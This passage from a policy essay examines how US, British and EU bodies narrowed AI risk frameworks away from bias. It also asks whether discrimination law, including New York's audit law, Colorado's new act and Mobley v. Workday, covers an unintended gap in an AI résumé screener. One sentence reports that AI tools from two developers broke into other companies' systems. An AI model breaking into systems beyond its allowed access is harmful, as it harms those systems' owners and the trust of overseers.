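The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, turned the order into purchasing rules and softened it slightly by omitting the phrase "such as DEI" from the principle of neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies so that contracts for language models require compliance. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which is how the BBQ benchmark tests for stereotypes. A vendor could therefore submit conventional fairness results under rules written against "woke AI", although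 nothing obliges it to.

Enforcement looks weak even for the ideological kind of bias. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belonged to a coalition that complained that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people.

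Developers still noticed the new meaning. In November 2025 Anthropic publicised its latest model's score of 94 per cent for political even-handedness. Eva Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that the administration was intensifying its campaign at the time.

These events partly confirm the 2024 prediction, since a hostile government did single out ideas associated with fairness. They don't show that the hostility spread to work on catastrophic risks. The order covers only federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models function. The budget office also exempted agencies' work on general standards for testing AI, which would include tests for weapons knowledge. Evidence of whether those tests suffered would have to come from the agency that runs them.

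### The American testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under President Biden. By February 2025, the institute's director had left, its parent body, NIST, had no permanent head, and Fortune (2025) was reporting alarm over possible layoffs at both. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems.

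So the word "safety" disappeared from the name while much of the narrow agenda survived. MeriTalk quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which has little to do with hiring discrimination. "Censorship" may refer to content moderation, one of the subjects the 2024 warning mentioned. The complaint about regulation is separate and would also apply to a framework confined to bioweapons.

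Political attacks soon reached people who talk about catastrophe. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took this mainly as a charge that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic, and disagreed because Clark and his colleagues seemed sincere. The accusation did not depend on fairness. In 2023, critics of the letter calling for a pause in AI development had said something similar from the other side of politics.

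In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). It did so even though Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals only with catastrophic risks and the company had advertised its political neutrality three months earlier. This was a dispute between a government and a supplier, so it is only indirect evidence about how politicians treat risk frameworks.

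In April 2026 the testing centre gained and lost a director within days, when the administration abandoned its choice (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. ABC News reported that it had also stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House.

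The government still acted on dangerous capabilities, however. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that sets up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to a first group of trusted partners. The federation objects that one official both writes and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

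The administration settled the details of its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

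### Protection or concession

One can read this record as a success for narrowing the focus to severe risks. In 2025 the government turned against diversity programmes in AI but kept tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. A year later it added a more powerful procedure for cyberattacks and put the country's main signals intelligence agency in charge. On this reading, work on severe risks kept its place in a hostile administration because it looked like national security work, and might have lost it if the same office had also published figures on racial gaps in hiring. The order came before the summer's disclosures about break-ins, so it was not simply a reaction to them.

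The record can also be read as showing that narrowing the centre's work gained it little. Within 14 months of Lutnick's announcement, the centre had lost two directors and stopped publishing, although he had already confined its evaluations to the kinds of risk that defenders of narrow frameworks care about most. Secret, voluntary testing for cyberattacks survived best. Researchers outside government now learn less from the centre about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. NIST's broad framework stayed online, including its coverage of fairness, but leaving an old document on a website requires almost nothing of a government.

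Much of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the administration disliked anything that might slow or embarrass American AI companies. Such a government would attack fairness as "woke" and warnings of catastrophe as "fear-mongering", but make exceptions for threats to its own security. If so, narrowing frameworks to catastrophic risk would help mainly with the catastrophic risks that officials already see as security matters. It would help less with loss of control, because addressing that risk requires restraints on the developers themselves.

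Narrowing may also lose support among voters. Participants in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and bias was among the risks they considered most pressing, along with misinformation and job losses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to their own lives. But its examples are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The two studies support covering present harms more clearly than covering discrimination, and average ratings may hide a wide gap between left and right on bias in particular. Legislators also answer to donors and party leaders, who may care more about the word "equity" than the average voter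 does.

### A comparison between countries

Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit in February 2025, four months before Lutnick narrowed the American one. The British government still paid for other work on discrimination and was not campaigning against it. Both institutes now have narrow remits, but the British one has about eight times the money, so a narrow remit is not enough to secure support. This comparison cannot show whether a narrow remit helps, because it includes no institute with a broad one.

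The evidence lacks a case of a public body that covered both fairness and catastrophic risk when a government hostile to diversity programmes came to power, and that continued to cover both. A researcher could look for such bodies in several countries, along with bodies that left fairness out and went through a similar change of government, and record how much money, how many staff and how many published tests each devoted to severe risks in the two years before and after. If the bodies covering both lost a fifth of their work on severe risks and the others lost none, the political case for leaving fairness out would be strong. If both groups lost a fifth, leaving fairness out would not have protected the work on severe risks.

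Even with good data, there are so few such institutes that one unusual country could decide the result. Officials who expect an attack may also narrow their remit in advance, in which case narrow bodies would do badly because they were already in danger. The comparison would be most convincing where the law fixed the remit years before the election, so that nobody could have chosen it with the new government in mind.

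## Whether other laws and institutions cover discrimination when risk frameworks omit it

Leaving discrimination out of a risk framework does little harm if someone else finds it and can make the responsible company correct it. Kyle relied on that assumption when he removed bias from the British institute's remit, and the EU's code of practice relies on it when it points to other laws. Whether the assumption holds depends on the country and on which of the companies behind a product the law applies to.

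### Who can find the gap and who can close it

A résumé screener can involve three kinds of company. A developer trains a general-purpose language model, a vendor turns it into a hiring product, and an employer, which lawyers call a deployer, uses the product to screen applicants.

An employer can compare pass rates in its own hiring, lower the score needed for an interview, have recruiters read the rejected résumés, or switch the screener off. It usually cannot inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it. The vendor can rewrite the model's instructions and sometimes fine-tune it. Editing the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release. Those developers don't see who applied for which job.

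Suppose again that 10,000 employers use the screener and each receives 300 applications a year from the disadvantaged group. A single employer would need more than 30 years to collect the nearly 10,000 applications per group that a reliable test requires. A vendor that could pool the records of all 10,000 employers would have enough in just over a day.

Employers and vendors can test with matched résumés without waiting, because they can write as many as they like. But an employer who finds a gap still needs someone else to repair the model. A law that only requires employers to test doesn't require anyone to fix the cause, though it puts some commercial pressure on vendors by giving employers a reason to drop a biased product.

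### Britain: a finished programme and an old law

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, one of the two programmes Kyle named, ended the month after he sent his letter. The Open University, one of the winners, says there were 75 entries. Four projects received just over £465,000 in total, according to the technology department's closing report, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (DSIT, 2025). That is less than 1 per cent of what the AI Security Institute receives in a year, and the department did not announce a second round in the report.

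One of the four projects studied almost exactly the résumé screener's problem. Coefficient Systems, a software company, generated CVs that differed only in the names and asked nine language models to rank them for four jobs. All the models showed some racial or gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model favoured women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post.

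An audit that combines jobs can miss a screener that favours women for one job and men for another. If the screener passes 52 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men for one job, and the reverse for another with the same number of applicants, it passes 50 per cent of each sex overall. Coefficient turned its method into a free toolkit for developers. It also found that many commercial screening products are "black boxes", whose workings an outsider cannot examine.

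AI assurance, Kyle's other example, means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. In September 2025 the department published a plan to build up the assurance industry, with an £11 million innovation fund. The fund is much larger than the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but it covers every kind of assurance, and no British law requires a private employer to buy a bias audit.

Most of Britain's protection comes from the Equality Act 2010, which long predates these programmes. A rejected applicant can bring a claim for indirect discrimination, the British term for disparate impact, to an employment tribunal. The employer then has to show that the practice was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The claim is normally against the employer, who may never have examined how the screener works. The applicant also has to suspect discrimination, and a single rejection gives little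 reason to suspect it.

Public employers have an additional duty to consider equality when they adopt a practice. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court said this did not excuse the police. A local council that bought the résumé screener would probably have to ask for evidence about the gap, while a private company would not.

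The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can sometimes influence vendors directly. In 2024 it published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. The audits were voluntary, but they changed products used by many employers, which a tribunal claim rarely does. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission both told DSIT that AI remains a priority.

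### The European Union: strong duties that start late

The EU's AI Act lists hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. The vendor of the résumé screener would be its "provider" and would have to examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. It would also have to document the system and correct it if it breaks the rules. The Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect bias. That removes one of the obstacles DSIT identified in Britain, where organisations struggle to obtain the data they need to compare groups.

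Providers of hiring systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. They can avoid the duties if a system on the list poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. Scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling, so the screener would probably not qualify for this exemption.

An employer has to follow the vendor's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is using the system. The Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who might be harmed and what the deployer will do about it. This requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers. A bank would therefore have to assess how its loan-scoring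 system affects people's rights, but not how its hiring screener does.

None of these duties applies to the screener yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date for hiring and credit systems to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. A private company's system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early, although few can leave a language model product unchanged for long.

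In the meantime, older EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination at work. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it, the employer has to prove there was none. Those facts are hard to establish. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though the employer's refusal to give any information could count against it in court. The Act will help somewhat by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, but an explanation of one rejection won't reveal a gap of two points.

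The developer of the underlying model has lighter duties in this area. It must give vendors documentation about the model's capabilities and limits and, if the model is among the most capable, address systemic risks. It has no general duty to repair a hiring gap that a vendor reports, unless it accepts that the gap is a systemic risk. A vendor that cannot retrain the model would have to work around the problem or choose another model.

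Small employers could face the same difficulty. A company that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants may count as the provider of a high-risk system under the law, and would then have to examine data it has never seen.

### The American federal retreat

Federal law in the United States still prohibits disparate impact in hiring, because Congress wrote the rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute. But the government has largely stopped enforcing the rule. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing the effects of hiring algorithms.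 In September 2025, it told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

An applicant harmed by the two-point gap, a pure case of disparate impact, can still sue, but without the help of a public agency that can demand the employer's records free of charge. Private claimants have to find their own lawyers and statisticians.

The retreat has gone further in schools. In July 2026 the Education Department withdrew its disparate impact rule, so it now treats a policy that harms one group more than another as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). In *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026), a department spokesperson said that earlier administrations had used disparate impact to push schools into disciplining pupils differently by race,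 and that this made classrooms unsafe. Critics quoted in the same article fear that discrimination will become easier to get away with.

On 3 December 2026 the department also withdrew Biden-era guidance on AI bias, which covered potentially problematic uses of AI in teaching (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). The guidance was one of 118 documents that the department called "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary" (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*). The department said the withdrawals would curb federal overreach, while an expert told Modan (2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*) that they would confuse schools.

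Guidance doesn't create legal duties, so the July decision matters more than the December one. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over unintentional racial discrimination under the main civil rights law for federally funded schools, which left only federal agencies able to act against it, through their own rules. Suppose a school's software for detecting AI-written essays wrongly flags pupils from one ethnic group twice as often as others. If nobody intended this, the pupils cannot bring a disparate impact claim under that law, and the department will no longer bring one for them, although a job applicant in the same position could sue.

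### New York City and the states

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most direct testing rule. Since 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the federal four-fifths rule, which is 0.96 for the résumé screener, and the employer publishes the results. The city's rules also let employers rely on an audit that pools their data, which helps with the problem of small numbers.

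But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. The law covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. Enforcement has also been weak, despite penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In December 2025 the state's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

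Colorado passed a much broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but never put it into effect. The legislature replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 and is narrower, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, sets out how it divides the work:

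- Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are, what categories of data they trained it on and how to use it properly.
- Deployers must give notice before using a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain it in plain language and say how the person can ask for a human to review it.
- In a discrimination case under state law, developers and deployers share liability according to fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended and it materially influenced the decision.

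These duties would give a rejected applicant more information than federal law does, but they mainly require documents, notices and reviews rather than measurements of gaps between groups. A recruiter who rereads one résumé may correct an obvious mistake but can't see the two-point gap.

Applicants cannot sue under the new act itself. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation first. His department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for a delay of at least a year. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules. Whichever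 side prevails, the screener would be an unlikely early target, because a gap of two points is not egregious and this one is unintended.

The start date of Colorado's AI law may also slip. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because xAI sued over the earlier law in April, although the attorney general's department was still preparing rules for January. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and singled out Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

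Connecticut took a simpler approach. Since October 2026, employers there cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that an AI system made or shaped the decision. Applicants must still prove that the system discriminates.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of whether applicants can hold a hiring-software vendor liable for discrimination is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage hiring. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false, that its tools assess only qualifications, and that they do not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Reuters story in Claims Journal,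 2026).

In July 2024 a California federal court held that a software vendor can be liable under federal law as an "agent" of the employers who use its product, if they delegate hiring functions to it (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, went further under California law, ruling that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). If these rulings stand, applicants can sue a company that can change the product for every employer at once.

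The case also shows one legal way to add up small losses. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a single age discrimination claim. Workday objected that employers use its recommendations differently and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that applicants faced one common policy, the use of Workday's AI system, and that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." California's SB 53, by contrast, counts only harm from a single incident.

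Proving the claim is harder, because different companies hold the evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which the customers own under Workday's contract, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). When the plaintiffs demanded the data from the customers, some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday.

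The ruling on privilege gives vendors that want to keep unwelcome results out of court a reason to run their bias tests through their lawyers. This also makes the results harder to share with employers and regulators. Courts could order disclosure in other circumstances, such as when a company had run the tests for ordinary business purposes.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and not to allow wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained so far does not include it. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features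 as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last comparison is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply, whatever the employer uses, so their individual accounts would not reveal a gap like the résumé screener's. But the missing age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to show a disparity and trace it to the software. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after the case began. If she grants them, each applicant will have to sue alone over losses that may be too small to detect individually.

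### The United Nations panel

The United Nations panel that Bengio and colleagues pointed to is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over US objections. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and reports to governments every year.

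The panel's remit is wide enough to include bias, so it could replace some of the evidence that the *International AI Safety Report* no longer collects. But its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel cannot test the résumé screener, hear an applicant's complaint or order a company to retrain a model, so national authorities would have to act on anything it found about hiring discrimination.

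### Where separate coverage is real, delayed or missing

The table shows how each regime would treat an unintended gap in the résumé screener, or in similar software used by a school.

| Regime | Who must test for the gap | Who may sue over it | Who must correct the product | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Public employers must consider it; private ones have no specific duty | Applicant, normally against the employer | No specific duty on the vendor | In force |
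| EU | Vendor, with monitoring by the employer | Applicant, normally against the employer | Vendor | Equality law in force; AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 |
| US federal law, hiring | No general duty | Applicant, against the employer and perhaps the vendor | A court could order changes | Private claims survive; agencies have withdrawn |
| US federal law, racial gaps in schools | No general duty | Nobody, if unintentional | Nobody | Rule withdrawn in July 2026 |
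| New York City | Employer, through an independent auditor | Applicant, under other laws | Nobody | In force, weakly enforced |
| Colorado | No clear duty to measure gaps | Applicant, under other laws | No clear duty | New law due on 1 January 2027 |

Existing laws best protect applicants who have good evidence against an employer. They can sue in Britain, the EU and the United States, and a frontier safety framework would add little to their claim. The closest substitute for a release condition is the EU's requirement that vendors check hiring products for bias before selling them, but it won't take effect for at least another year. Colorado's law will take effect sooner but offers applicants less protection.

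The largest omission is that no regime discussed here clearly requires the developer of a general-purpose model to measure gaps between groups before release or to repair them afterwards. If a gap comes from the model itself, thousands of vendors and employers may each have to discover it, and most of them can only work around it. A developer could measure and repair such gaps without adding discrimination to its frontier safety framework, for example by publishing results from matched résumés and committing to investigate gaps that vendors report. Until a law or contract requires something like this, "handled elsewhere" is a more accurate description of what happens to some employers after they discriminate than of what happens to the model.
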